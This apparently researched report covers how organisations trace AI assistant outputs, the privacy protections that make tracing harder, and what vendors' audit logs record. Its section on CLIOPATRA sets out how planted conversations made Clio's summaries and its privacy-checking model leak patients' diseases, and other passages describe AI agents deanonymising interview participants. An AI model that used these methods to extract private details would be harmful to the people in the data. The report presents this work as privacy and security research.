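Inside an organisation, researchers can link records of AI use to records of the work itself. This is easiest in software departments, where programmers submit each change as a *pull request*, which colleagues review before it is merged into the main code. The system keeps the author, reviews, dates and any later reversal together.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used these records to follow 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate" for AI-assisted work. Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline, while the share merged and the share later reversed both stayed flat. AI-authored pull requests grew to about 90% of the total. They were typically larger than the others, but the company merged them at the same rate as other pull requests of similar size from the same developer.

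The review records make it less certain that the company doubled its output without a loss of quality, as these figures alone suggest. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. If these percentages cover the same periods as the growth figure, the number of pull requests without human review grew about ninefold, from about 11 out of every 100 at the start to about 99 out of every 310 later.

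The flat merge rate is weaker evidence of steady quality because the check before merging changed late in the study, when the company began sending some requests through AI review and automatic approval. An AI system then influenced both the work and one of the measures of its quality. Reversals are a better test, but they miss faults that nobody notices. AI-authored requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, a delay that neither the merge rate nor the reversal rate reflects.

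Outsiders who study public code can see less of this process. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations and finds traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. This is a minimum, since pasted code may carry no mark. AI-marked requests received human review less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active accounts caused much of it.

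Anthropic can study AI use among its own staff because it both employs them and provides the tools. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed employees as they adopted AI tools and found that their output rose. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, recorded code changes per engineer rose about 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026, contracts processed per legal employee 3.1-fold and deals per salesperson 1.7-fold. For one analysis, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents during the period with 74 who did not.

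The comparison doesn't establish how much of the increase the agents caused. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that engineers chose when to adopt the tools, and those with more ambitious projects may have had more reason to adopt them. The researchers found no difference between human and AI-written code in several signs that code was later corrected or deleted, but acknowledged that these don't capture every aspect of quality. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more value. In an earlier Anthropic survey, the company's technical staff estimated that their productivity had risen by 50%, far less than a fivefold rise in code changes, though the two figures cover different periods.

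The legal department's figure is the closest to the castings case. A count of contracts would rise whether or not the payment terms were right. Reading everything might not be practical either, since Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

### Giving out licences at random

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when workers choose whether to adopt a tool. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports an experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot at 56 large firms. The firms randomly allocated licences among more than 6,000 workers, giving each a 50% chance, and most firms kept to the allocation for at least six months. Microsoft's existing telemetry recorded how workers in both groups handled email, meetings and documents, so the researchers could compare the groups without asking workers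 to estimate how much time they had saved.

On average, only 38% of the workers with a licence used Copilot in a given week. Comparing everyone who was offered a licence with everyone who wasn't keeps the two groups comparable, but it mixes users with non-users, which affects the size of the measured effect. Researchers can estimate the effect on those who used Copilot because they had a licence by dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in use. This assumes that a licence affects work only through use of Copilot.

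*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) contains an example where that assumption seems doubtful. Large, short meetings rose by 0.085 among workers with a licence, from an average of 1.08 before the experiment, and the corresponding estimate for users was 0.19. The increase occurred only at the very start, probably because many companies held Copilot training sessions. The licence led to the extra meetings, but the software's outputs may have had nothing to do with them. Because the telemetry included dates, researchers could recognise this instead of concluding from the estimates alone that Copilot creates meetings.

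Workers with Copilot also opened fewer individual emails, which the researchers consider unsurprising if the software was summarising email threads. The telemetry can't show what the summaries left out. Suppose the castings buyer was emailed about the new contract but read only a summary that didn't mention it. Her record would contain one fewer opened email, which a study might count as time saved.

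### What each side can establish

| | Provider's conversation logs | Organisation's work records |
|---|---|---|
| What they link | A request, an output and an account; in some studies, the user's survey answers | AI use by a worker or on a code change, and later reviews, merges, emails, meetings or completed contracts |
| What they miss | Edits and approvals elsewhere; whether anyone used the output; effects on other people; use of other providers' models | Often the wording of the request and the documents behind the output; use through private accounts; errors that nobody noticed |
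| What they can support | Which tasks people bring to a product, how this changes, and how much input users give within it | Whether the amount and handling of work changed; with random assignment, whether access to the tool caused the change |

Of the studies from inside organisations, the pull-request study has the strongest link to the workflow, because each code change keeps the same identifier from submission to merging. The Copilot experiment has the strongest causal evidence, but it measures only average effects across workers, so it can't show which emails or documents changed because of Copilot.

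Combining the provider's records with the organisation's would require a shared identifier. Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on grouping API requests into sessions without compromising privacy. Without waiting for that research, a deployer could have its application store the provider's response identifier next to its own ticket number. The manufacturer could then compare disputes over letters the assistant drafted with disputes over letters buyers wrote themselves, without giving the model provider access to its contracts or mail.

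## Tests of privacy protection for logs and summaries

Storing the provider's response identifier next to a ticket number would help the manufacturer trace a disputed letter, but it would also tie the request more firmly to the employee who made it. The time, user, document and task that make a record traceable also identify people. A company can disguise these fields, remove them, limit who reads them or publish only totals. The measures that protect people best generally also make records hardest to trace.

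### Identifying the buyer from a pseudonymised trace

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the buyer's name with "user 27" before giving the castings trace to an analyst. This is pseudonymisation, because a separately held list can turn the code back into a name. The analyst doesn't have the list, but can see that user 27 opened the castings contract at 10:02 on 9 June. If only six of the assistant's forty users can open the castings folder, and only one of those six was at work that morning, the analyst can identify the buyer. If the code is the same in every trace, the analyst can also read her other requests, including any about her health or a new job.

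Researchers in process mining, which uses event logs to reconstruct how organisations work, studied this problem before AI assistants were common. *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining* (2020) measures the risk by how often a case has a combination of events and attributes that no other case shares. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (2021) describes an intersection attack, which compares logs released by several organisations about overlapping groups of people. In its example, two hospitals replace patients' ages with age groups, but each log may still contain only one case that fits a known transfer between the hospitals.

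The manufacturer could round the times to the nearest day so that more buyers fit the trace. This would make it harder for the investigator to match the 10:04 draft with the 10:31 letter.

### Removing personal details from text

Automatic redaction can remove personal details with little delay. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared four ways of removing these details from text before it reaches a language model, using a sample workflow that turns résumés into profiles. Pattern matching, which looks for fixed formats such as those of phone numbers, caught 88.9% of the details but missed every name not known in advance. The other three, which used name-recognition software, caught them all. The fastest of these took a median of 13.48 milliseconds, or 0.15% of the model's response time.

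The perfect scores come from one workflow, and other documents are harder to redact. For *RedactionBench* (2026), Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues labelled 200 documents from 11 fields and asked 85 people what they would redact. The participants agreed with 89.4% of the labels for details that must always be redacted, but with only 47.7% for details whose redaction depended on context. In the castings letter, the supplier's name is harmless inside the purchasing department but may be confidential at the software firm that stores the trace. Someone has to decide who will read the text before any tool can settle such cases.

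*RAT-Bench* (2026) measures whether a language model can infer enough from redacted text to identify a person. Even the best redaction tools were far from perfect, especially when the text contained indirect identifiers, such as a combination of age and occupation. *RedacBench* (2026) includes emails from the energy company Enron, which resemble the text a purchasing department handles. Leading models struggled to remove everything sensitive while keeping the text useful.

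Three studies tried to identify people in 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published about professionals' use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used AI agents with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an agent claimed to identify 11 of the 125 scientists in the dataset, but the transcripts partly contradicted two of the matches. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covers all 1,250 interviews and reports a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them (9.9%) after a first pass. A candidate isn't a confirmed identification, and the results varied from run to run.

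Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish descriptions of their projects. Buyers don't publish descriptions of their work, but a colleague who reads a redacted request about late payment for castings may be able to identify the buyer without a web search.

### References, restricted access and short retention

Storing references instead of text hides the supplier's prices from most readers, but a reference may still contain the contract's number. If the reference is a hash of the contract, a reader with a copy can compute the same hash and confirm that user 27 opened the contract. A hash that also depends on a secret key would prevent this for readers without the key.

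With restricted access, the company keeps the full record but lets few people read it. Anthropic tried a strict version in 2026, when three outside research groups studied Claude conversations through Clio (now called Anthropic Insights). Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), this made errors hard to catch. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users. Someone investigating the castings letter would have the same difficulty if she received only a description of the input.

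Short retention limits how much a thief or a curious employee can find. At a steady volume of work, a company that deletes records after 30 days holds about 92% less than one that deletes them after a year. Records can still be read during those 30 days, and deleting them removes the evidence for disputes that begin as late as the castings claim. As with sampling, the manufacturer could make an exception for letters to outsiders.

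### Publishing only group summaries

Summaries of many conversations can still contain details from one of them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations, then searched for them in the summaries of each group of conversations. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 groups with planted strings revealed at least one. This isn't surprising, because so many of the conversations contained planted strings.

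Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and removed recognisable patterns from the summaries. No planted string appeared, but this was to be expected because the removal rules included patterns for those strings. The number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. Unlike Clio, Mehta set no minimum number of separate users per group.

Readers can sometimes recover a small group that a company has left out from the figures it publishes. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a published group has 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't consider this a harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. That is unlikely with Anthropic's millions of users but could easily happen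 in a purchasing department of eight people.

### An attack on Clio and Anthropic's reply

*CLIOPATRA* tests whether an attacker can extract private details from Clio's summaries. The attacker knows a few facts about a person and plants conversations that are meant to be grouped with that person's and make the group's summary reveal more about them. The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They added 100 artificial medical conversations, one for each invented patient, to 1,000 conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn their disease.

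The attack extracted the disease in up to 65% of cases, the paper's headline figure, on a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen models. With Claude models, the attacker named a disease for 17% of the patients and was right every time. An AI model that guessed from the known facts alone was right for 22%, but it couldn't identify which of its guesses were correct. The attack's main advantage over guessing was therefore certainty about a small share of patients.

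The attack also became less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the share of patients whose disease the attacker confidently extracted fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

Clio's layers of protection failed together, as Tamkin and colleagues had warned could happen. Although Claude was instructed to omit private information, 49% of its summaries of the patients' conversations included the disease. The model that checks group descriptions then flagged none of the 163 that revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them the top privacy rating. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or addresses and that age and gender were common information. Those reasons hold for each detail separately, but the attacker was combining the details.

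When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described planned measures, including better filtering. In its appendix of August 2026, it said that planting conversations was possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker wouldn't know the research question or the sampling period, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling, minimum group sizes, and automated and human review. Anthropic had also given privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published summaries. They identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

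*CLIOPATRA* responds that the audit assumed an outsider who works only from published data, but that the outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance. It also cites reports of malicious users feeding large numbers of conversations into Claude.

Random sampling seems to be Anthropic's best argument, because *CLIOPATRA* included the patient's conversation in the analysed data in every experiment. If a study drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, any given conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of being included. But this protection depends on a high volume of traffic, so a manufacturer that summarised every conversation of its forty users would not have it.

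### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a limit that holds whatever an attacker knows or plants. Let `D` be a set of records and `D'` the same set with one record added or removed. Let `M` be a method that turns a set of records into a published result, using some randomness. `M` is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set `S` of possible results:

`Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D') in S] + δ`

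The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives more protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance, such as 0.00001, for cases that exceed this limit.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to publish how many employees asked the assistant about resigning. The true number is 12 if the buyer asked and 11 if she didn't. The manufacturer adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is as likely to be positive as negative and has an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the probability of publishing 12 or more is 0.50 if she asked and 0.184 if she didn't. The first probability is 2.72 times the second, which equals the limit of `e^1`.

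A manager who initially put the chance at 50% could be at most 73% sure after reading the number. With ε = 0.1 the limit would be 52%, and with ε = 5 it would be 99.3%. At ε = 0.1 the noise has an average size of 10, which makes a count of 12 useless but hardly affects a count of 12,000.

### Urania and the loss of detail

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, applied differential privacy to summaries of chatbot use. Their system, built at Google, works like this:

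1. A model summarises each conversation, and the software converts the summary into numbers, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the groups, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that seem too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent words.
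5. A model writes a description of the group from those keywords alone.

The guarantee doesn't depend on a model obeying an instruction to omit private details, because the model in step 5 never sees a conversation. The protection does make the summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues measured how much the topics of Urania's summaries overlapped with those of a simplified version of Clio without formal protection. The totals for ε below are sums of the amounts for each stage, including building the keyword list.

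| Liu and colleagues' label | Total ε | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the very low and high privacy settings. Even the high setting has an ε of 5, which could let the manager in the resignation example become 99.3% sure. That is the worst case, and the actual leakage is probably much smaller, but the guarantee alone is weak at every setting in the table.

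In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected system placed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania placed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries in 62–70% of comparisons. But when the judge scored each system's summaries separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so the preference is little evidence that Urania's summaries are good.

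Liu and colleagues also tested whether a simple detector could tell if a sensitive conversation had been in the data. It scored 0.53 on Urania and 0.58 on the unprotected system, where 0.5 is guessing. With 200 runs, that difference could easily be due to chance. In the harder test in *CLIOPATRA*, when the attacker named a disease, it was right 15–51% of the time against Urania with ε = 25, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε = 50, it was right 58–100% of the time. At ε = 25 the formal limit is a factor of about 72 billion, so it guarantees practically nothing. The protection came from the noise, which sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description.

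Google has since used Urania on real conversations, for *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026). Other Google researchers, Chen, Ni and colleagues, tried to recover more detail in *SHIP* (2026). They start from the questions that analysts want to answer, sort each conversation into categories, and release an artificial table with similar totals and connections between categories. With ε = 10, an AI agent given only SHIP's table correctly answered 58.7% of factual questions about WildChat, compared with 7.0% when given only Urania's summaries. The comparison favours SHIP, which was designed for such questions, whereas Urania is meant for open-ended exploration.

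When conversations passed through several topics, SHIP's table contained too many short sequences and lost the long ones. A similar table about purchasing could probably show how often buyers ask for letters, but not how often a search, a draft, a legal check and a dispatch occurred in that order.

Urania's guarantee also covers a single conversation rather than a person. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that someone with many conversations can affect both how conversations are grouped and the statistics of several groups. With δ = 0, an ε of 1 for one conversation becomes 10 for a user with ten conversations. The paper's method avoids this by combining each user's conversations and capping their total influence before adding noise.

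### What happens to the four links

| Protection | Links it keeps | Links it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | All four, for whoever holds the list of names | The user link for other readers, unless the time and document identify the person |
| Redaction | The workflow link; the content link if document identifiers remain | The user link; the outcome link if the ticket number or the other party's name goes |
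| References instead of text | All four, while the text exists and the investigator can open it | The content link, if someone deletes the text |
| Restricted access | All four, for authorised readers | All four, for everyone else |
| Short retention | All four, until deletion | All four, after deletion |
| Group summaries | General patterns, such as which tasks are common | All four, for any single output |
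| Differential privacy | The same patterns, with less detail about rare tasks | All four, for any single output |

### Promises about totals and about one letter

With differential privacy, a company can promise its employees that taking part will change the probability of any published result by no more than a stated factor, which is set by a parameter called ε. For the promise to mean much, the company has to protect each person rather than each conversation, choose a small ε and add up the ε of every release. The promise doesn't cover what a total reveals about everyone in a group. If a manufacturer reports that nearly all its buyers use the assistant for letters to suppliers, readers can infer that a particular buyer probably does too, whether or not her records were in the data. Without differential privacy, a company can report only that certain people tried to identify users by certain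 methods and failed.

Neither promise can be made for a record that explains the castings letter. Suppose a tool reports that the old contract was in the model's input, and does so with a probability of 0.99 when the letter's trace is in the data and 0.01 when it isn't. Ignoring the tiny δ, the formula requires `e^ε` to be at least 99, so ε must be at least 4.6. If the tool could never give that answer without the trace, no value of ε would be large enough. The investigator needs an answer that depends on a single record, but differential privacy requires the result to be almost the same with or without that record. Chen and colleagues leave out questions about individual records as "inherently less compatible with privacy".

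The manufacturer can make promises only about how such a record is handled. It can tell the buyer who may open the trace, for what reasons and for how long, and that it will log each access.

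## What practitioners report about obstacles

Many people who run AI systems report that their records are incomplete or scattered, or that they aren't allowed to keep records. These reports come from workshops, interviews and surveys, which are better at revealing what goes wrong than how often it happens.

### NIST's workshops

The widest collection of such accounts is in the NIST report on monitoring by Rao and colleagues. In April and May 2025, they held three online workshops, one with 33 federal employees, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. Participants included staff from more than ten federal agencies. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the published quotations come from notes and are near-verbatim. Two reviewers sorted the comments into themes and did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

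The evidence for the obstacles that affect tracing is uneven:

| Obstacle | Evidence in the NIST report | Effect in the castings case |
|---|---|---|
| Logs scattered across distributed systems | A brief workshop comment; three papers | The investigator has to join records from several systems |
| No view of what outside applications do with data | Workshop comments; several papers | The manufacturer can't see how the assistant assembled the model's input |
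| Staff use of personal accounts | One quoted comment | The company may have no record of the request |
| Underused telemetry | One quoted comment | The company has data on use that nobody examines |
| Unclear user intent | Two papers, no workshop comment | The request doesn't show whether the buyer wanted a note or a letter |
| Cost | Comments from several attendees; several papers | The company keeps fewer records, or nobody reads them |
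| Monitoring that invades privacy | Several comments; several papers | The company may not store the buyer's request or the supplier's prices |

The report can't show how common any of these obstacles is. Attendees named the problems that occurred to them, and nobody asked each organisation which problems on a list it had. Rao and colleagues counted comments by type of monitoring, but one person can contribute several. The comments are also anonymous, so a complaint about logs could have come from a hospital, a model provider or a professor. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and only about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, though they could choose more than one role. Attendees also suggested some of the papers, so the papers aren't an independent check on the comments.

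### Logs in separate places

Descriptions of particular systems give details that the workshop comment on fragmented logs lacked. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a group of agents that help staff monitor a company's computer systems. Five of them record their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry, but each writes its own log. The agents don't pass a shared trace context to one another, so to follow a request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent it reached. The problem is probably common in other systems, since it occurs even in one built for monitoring.

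Companies have less control over the logs of tools they buy. *Soei* (2026) describes the session logs of coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code as vendor-specific and incomplete, in formats that change without notice. A program that collects these logs may therefore stop working after an update. On Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found no view of traces and no searchable log history, and developers could fetch only recent entries.

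The way organisations adopt AI may explain some of the fragmentation. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops with Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes. It reports that less experienced organisations often get quick results from single projects but then struggle with fragmented tools and practices. Each project can choose its own way of logging before anyone needs to follow a task from one project's system to another's. The paper recommends a common framework, but the consortium behind it includes IBM, Red Hat and other firms that sell AI infrastructure and so have an interest in that advice.

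In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. None covered monitoring of a whole system, from data preparation to the business process that uses the output. The most frequently reported challenge, in 31 sources, was locating a fault among connected components. However, about a quarter of all mentions of challenges came from the 39 sources that were websites for monitoring tools, and companies that sell fault-finding software have a reason to describe fault-finding as difficult.

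### Linking predictions to their inputs

Machine-learning teams often develop a model in a computational notebook, a document that shows code, results and comments together. The developer sees each intermediate result and can stop if something looks wrong. When the code later runs automatically, the developer no longer sees these results, so the team needs records of them.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, Shome, Cruz and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners about this change for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026). They recruited the practitioners, all based in Europe, through their own contacts and social media. The interviews covered machine learning in general, so they are only indirect evidence about language-model assistants.

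Some practitioners saved intermediate data so that they could inspect it or restart after a crash. Others used tools that stored each experiment's settings and results. Shome and colleagues report that only one participant described a full audit trail, which linked each prediction to its inputs and the pipeline's settings. That participant's team used it to investigate odd outputs. The trail corresponds to the content link and the model version in the castings case. As described, it doesn't include who made the request or what happened afterwards.

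Another participant's team marked the part of its internet traffic that no model had served, so it could retrain on data its own models had not influenced. Similarly, the manufacturer could mark letters that buyers wrote without the assistant.

Some teams cannot keep an audit trail because of confidentiality. One participant said it was essential not to store any of the sensitive client data their team handled. According to Shome and colleagues, such teams have to rely on weaker signals such as user feedback. An attendee at the NIST workshops doubted that automated requests for feedback would help, because most people ignore them and only the unhappy respond. In the castings case, the buyer was satisfied with the draft in June, so the first useful feedback was the supplier's claim in August.

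This problem probably affects many agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. In that group, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, which described contracts that bar model providers from training on user data. Such contracts don't settle who inside the company may read a trace.

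### AI use outside the company's systems

The castings buyer might have pasted the contract into a chatbot on her own phone. The company would then have the letter on its mail server but no record of the request, the files used, the model version or the draft. Researchers call the use of AI outside an organisation's approved arrangements *shadow AI*.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work. Free public tools were more common than employer-provided ones (70% against 42%), and some people evidently used both. In the same study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it. These two figures don't measure shadow AI exactly, because an employee can break a policy by giving a confidential file to an approved assistant, or keep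 quiet about using a tool the employer provided.

The other figures in *Detecting Shadow AI* come from companies with products to sell. In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI tools that employers can approve instead. IBM, which sells security and AI governance software, reported in 2025 that only 37% of organisations had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. A company can have a policy without knowing which tools its staff use, so the share that does know could be lower.

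A list of approved tools wouldn't completely solve the problem. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) notes that AI features built into ordinary business software can also make it harder for an organisation to see what its staff are doing. For example, a buyer might press a "rewrite" button in an approved mail program without the IT department knowing that the button sends text to a language model.

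Bans on generative AI can make its outputs harder to trace, because staff have a reason to remove the evidence an investigator would look for and their managers may have a reason not to ask. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) studied blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used generative AI at companies that prohibited it. One said they needed it in meetings to find a colleague's chat message without keeping people waiting. Participants also took care not to leave behind AI-generated material that could get them into trouble. Another participant, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had ignored their AI use when they seemed to use it responsibly and their work improved.

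### Money and staff

Several attendees at the NIST workshops named cost as an obstacle, especially for long agent tasks and for monitoring that requires human review. One said customers have no incentive to pay extra for monitoring features until they are convinced the features are worth having. The workshop report gives no amounts, so it can't show whether storage, computing or labour costs most.

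Other evidence suggests that labour is the larger problem. Duke's hospitals could store all the text their record-search system processed with about a gigabyte of storage a day. A person reading agent traces as fast as the TRAIL annotators would get through only 12 to 16 in an eight-hour day. A company could avoid much of this work by reading traces only after a complaint, but it would find few mistakes before other people did.

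The sources agree most clearly about skills and coordination. NIST's attendees reported difficulty hiring experts and training existing staff. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 30 sources mentioned unclear responsibilities or missing skills, while only eight mentioned cost. That gap may be exaggerated, because the makers of monitoring tools have little reason to advertise what monitoring costs. But the review also found that software handles most detection and alerting, while people still do much of the investigation.

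Shome and colleagues give an example of the damage poor coordination can do. At one company, developers deliberately didn't tell the operations team about some decisions, to save time. A change to a database query then altered the data without causing a visible failure. The participant who described it thought the damage could have come close to millions of euros. The company later added automatic alerts.

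More logging might not have prevented this, because the operations team also needed to know that the query had changed. Jönsson and colleagues list nine roles in running an AI application, including legal staff and experts in the business area. In the castings case, the legal department might know that the new contract had replaced the old one and the IT department which folder the assistant could read, but somebody would have to be responsible for connecting those two facts.

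### Stated and actual practice

None of these surveys shows how many organisations can trace an agent's output. Pan and colleagues came closest to surveying the right population, but none of their 13 numbered findings is about tracing. They recruited respondents largely through AI events, an online course and professional networks, and warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Teams with working agents and good habits were probably more willing to take part.

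Self-reports may also overstate how much people check agents' work. In the same survey, 74% of respondents with deployed agents said they relied on human evaluation, and interviewees described people as the final verifiers. Nobody inspected the systems to confirm this, although Pan and colleagues are pursuing direct audits as follow-up work. Audits could find less checking than people report. In the pull-request study at the company with a "2x mandate", records showed a fall in human review that a manager who said "we review our AI's code" might not have noticed.

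Claims about monitoring tools need similar caution. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources presented a tool or method. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, reports that more than 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product and that incident resolution became 20–30% faster. The review lists this among the claims without an evaluation.

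Surveys probably understate shadow AI, by contrast, because people who hide their AI use from an employer may also hide it from a survey. The true figures could exceed 44% and 61%. An organisation that traces most of the AI use it knows about may therefore wrongly believe that it traces most AI use.

The word "tracing" also makes surveys hard to interpret. A company with standard recording software could truthfully say that it traces its agents, even if the default settings leave out every prompt, document and reply. A survey would be more informative if researchers also picked an output from ten weeks earlier, asked the organisation to identify the user, documents and model version behind it, and measured how quickly and accurately it answered.

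## What commercial workplace assistants record

The product a company buys partly determines whether it can identify the user, documents and model version behind a ten-week-old output. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all let business customers retrieve records of their staff's use. These records differ in what they contain, how long they last and which subscription includes them, and the vendors keep changing them. Anthropic, for instance, began recording which Google application a Claude session came from only on 5 October 2026, according to its *Retrieve session transcripts*.

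### Copilot's audit records

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a company's files, emails and chats, and works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. Each exchange creates a record in the company's audit log. Microsoft includes these records in Audit (Standard), its basic auditing service, so a company with auditing on needs no further setup. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a guide for administrators, notes that auditing is on by default for business customers. Searching the log requires one of two audit roles in Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal.

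A record can contain:

- the user, the time and the user's region;
- the application, and the document, chat or meeting that the user had open;
- each file, email or other item that Copilot accessed, with its name, identifier, location and *sensitivity label*, a tag such as "confidential" that the company attaches;
- whether Copilot read, created or changed the item, and any policy that blocked it;
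- whether the software detected an attack through hidden instructions in an item, as in the EchoLeak case;
- the name and version of the model, and of any custom agent or plugin;
- identifiers for the question and the answer.

The text of the question and answer is stored elsewhere. Like OpenTelemetry's conventions, the record has no field for a document's version, so an investigator might open a newer version than the one Copilot used.

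The same log can cover other companies' AI applications, but Microsoft charges for those records by volume and keeps them for 180 days.

A Microsoft training page says the audit log leaves out changes to Copilot's settings, but the current documentation says it includes them. The training page is probably older. It also says that the records don't identify the user's device and that auditing doesn't work for Copilot in Teams when meeting transcripts are off. An administrator should test these points before relying on either page.

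### One request, several searches

Suppose the manufacturer had used Copilot instead of the software firm's assistant. To reconstruct the castings letter, an investigator would need to:

1. Search the audit log for Copilot records from 9 June. The right one has the buyer's name, the chat application, a thread identifier and the identifiers of two messages. It doesn't contain the words "sixty days".
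2. Read the list of accessed items in the same record, here the old contract and the two emails. This is the weak form of the content link.
3. Find the wording of the question and the answer. Copilot keeps a copy in the buyer's mailbox, which the legal department can search with *eDiscovery* tools, software for finding evidence in legal disputes. Purview's activity explorer can also display the text, but, as Microsoft notes, only with the right permissions and policies.
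4. Open the contract and check in the file library whether anyone has changed it since June.
5. Search the sent mail for the letter and compare it with Copilot's answer, because the audit record has no field for a message the buyer sent later.

The investigator could also export the company's Copilot records and search them for the old contract's identifier to find other requests that used the contract. Few tools in this field make it so easy to search from a document to the requests that used it.

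The third step can be awkward. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test in which the writer retrieved his own exchanges and found that the preview text of some answers was blank. The mailbox copy held the full answer in encoded form, next to a list of the files consulted. Decoding it was easy, but someone who saw only the blank preview might have concluded that Copilot had stored no answer. For agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio, Microsoft promises only that Purview "attempts to retrieve" the chat text.

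A good list of the files an assistant accessed can also create work in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that an opponent could demand the files Copilot accessed because they might be relevant. In the castings dispute, the supplier's lawyers could ask for both emails even if neither had influenced the letter.

### Exports from ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI makes compliance records available to customers on its Enterprise and Edu plans. Unlike Copilot's audit log, these records include the text of conversations. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) lists conversations, uploaded files, memories, users and the settings of custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions).

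OpenAI provides the data through a log whose existing entries never change and a separate interface that returns the state of the workspace at the time of the query. The interface is unsuitable for reconstructing in August how the workspace was set up in June, because someone may have changed a custom GPT's instructions in between.

OpenAI keeps the log for only 30 days, which is too short for the castings claim, and tells customers who need records for longer to keep downloading it. The program that downloads the log needs maintenance. In March 2026 OpenAI moved conversations to a new log and announced that it would remove the old download route on 5 June. If OpenAI kept to that date, a program still using the old route would have missed a conversation on 9 June.

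Enkrypt AI, which sells a security product that reads these logs, says the logs also contain the queries ChatGPT sends to connected applications and the results that come back. If so, the logs could preserve the contract's text as ChatGPT received it, even if someone later changed the original file.

### Exports from Claude Enterprise

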